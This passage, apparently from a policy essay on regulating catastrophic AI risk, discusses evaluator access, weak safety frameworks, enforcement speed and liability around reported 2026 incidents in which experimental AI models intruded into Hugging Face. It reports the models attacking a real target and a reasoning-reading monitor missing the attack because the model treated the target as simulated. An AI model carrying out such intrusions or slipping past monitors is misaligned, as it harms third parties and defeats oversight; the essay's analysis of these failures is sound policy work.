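METR is only partly comparable to a bank examiner. Examiners generally have to keep their findings confidential, but a bank cannot send them away, and their agency can order the bank to change. METR can publish its findings but cannot order anything, and it is there because Anthropic agreed to let it in. METR's separate investigation of the four intrusions had an initial term of eight weeks, which both sides must agree to extend. METR and Goodfire also differ in their financial ties to developers. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers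 for its evaluations, while Goodfire is a start-up whose investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

This access has already proved useful. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four intrusions, which its staff found while gathering transcripts for METR.

### Hollow compliance

The worst problem with New York's hiring law was that employers could quietly decide it did not cover them. That should not recur with catastrophic-risk rules, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and people would notice a missing safety framework.

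The frameworks' content is a bigger worry. SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. Bonta's allegation about the 80 incidents recalls the New York employers that kept their audits to themselves. Internal oversight can also be nominal. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying *Politico*, reports that when Bonta cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, he obtained a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The intrusion happened despite that agreement.

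A company can also keep all its promises and still miss the danger. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It later tested a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated. It relied on the reasoning of the model it was checking, much as a clerk might rely on a credit score to judge whether that score is right.

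Anthropic also changed its own account. In July it described the intrusions as closer to operational failures, and in September it withdrew that view and called the models' behaviour misaligned. It deserves credit for the correction, but a regulator relying on the first report would have been misinformed for weeks.

### Speed, and what happens before a ruling

The French Uber drivers waited six years for a fine against the company. A refused borrower or a blocked driver can at least claim compensation later, but a fine six years after a pandemic would not help the people it killed. Slow enforcement is tolerable for catastrophic risk only if somebody can intervene quickly before the harm occurs.

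Regulators can sometimes stop an AI product quickly. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced an order for OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy within a day and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. But that order applied to a product already on the market. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental models in an internal test, so a power to block releases would not have stopped them. Government evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would have had a better chance.

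Supporters of liability and disclosure reply that companies change their behaviour long before any judgment. The Home Office dropped its visa tool before a hearing, and Uber ended its automatic suspensions years before it was fined. There is similar evidence about AI developers. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that, within a month of the Raine lawsuit, Bonta said he was "encouraged" by the steps OpenAI had taken. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. LASST sued weeks later.

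The timing makes it hard to say what caused the slowdown. Fifteen states had demanded explanations from OpenAI that month (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and their letter warned the company to preserve documents, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to repair its reputation. Disclosure seems to have prompted action faster than the threat of a lawsuit. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out nine days after OpenAI revealed its own intrusion, and it urged other labs to do similar reviews.

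But lawsuits can discourage companies from disclosing the information that makes the suits possible. LASST based much of its complaint on OpenAI's technical report, and the eight attorneys general cited the company's own admissions. Other developers will have noticed, which is a good reason to make incident reports compulsory, including for intrusions that injure nobody.

Liability also deters less as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts deal with this by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where a company had risked a much larger disaster. Neither LASST nor Bonta has asked for damages over the Hugging Face intrusion, though it looks like a natural test of his proposal. Bonta seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he sued. If a court counted each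 of the 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. Other ways of counting violations can produce far larger sums, but the order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the penalties.
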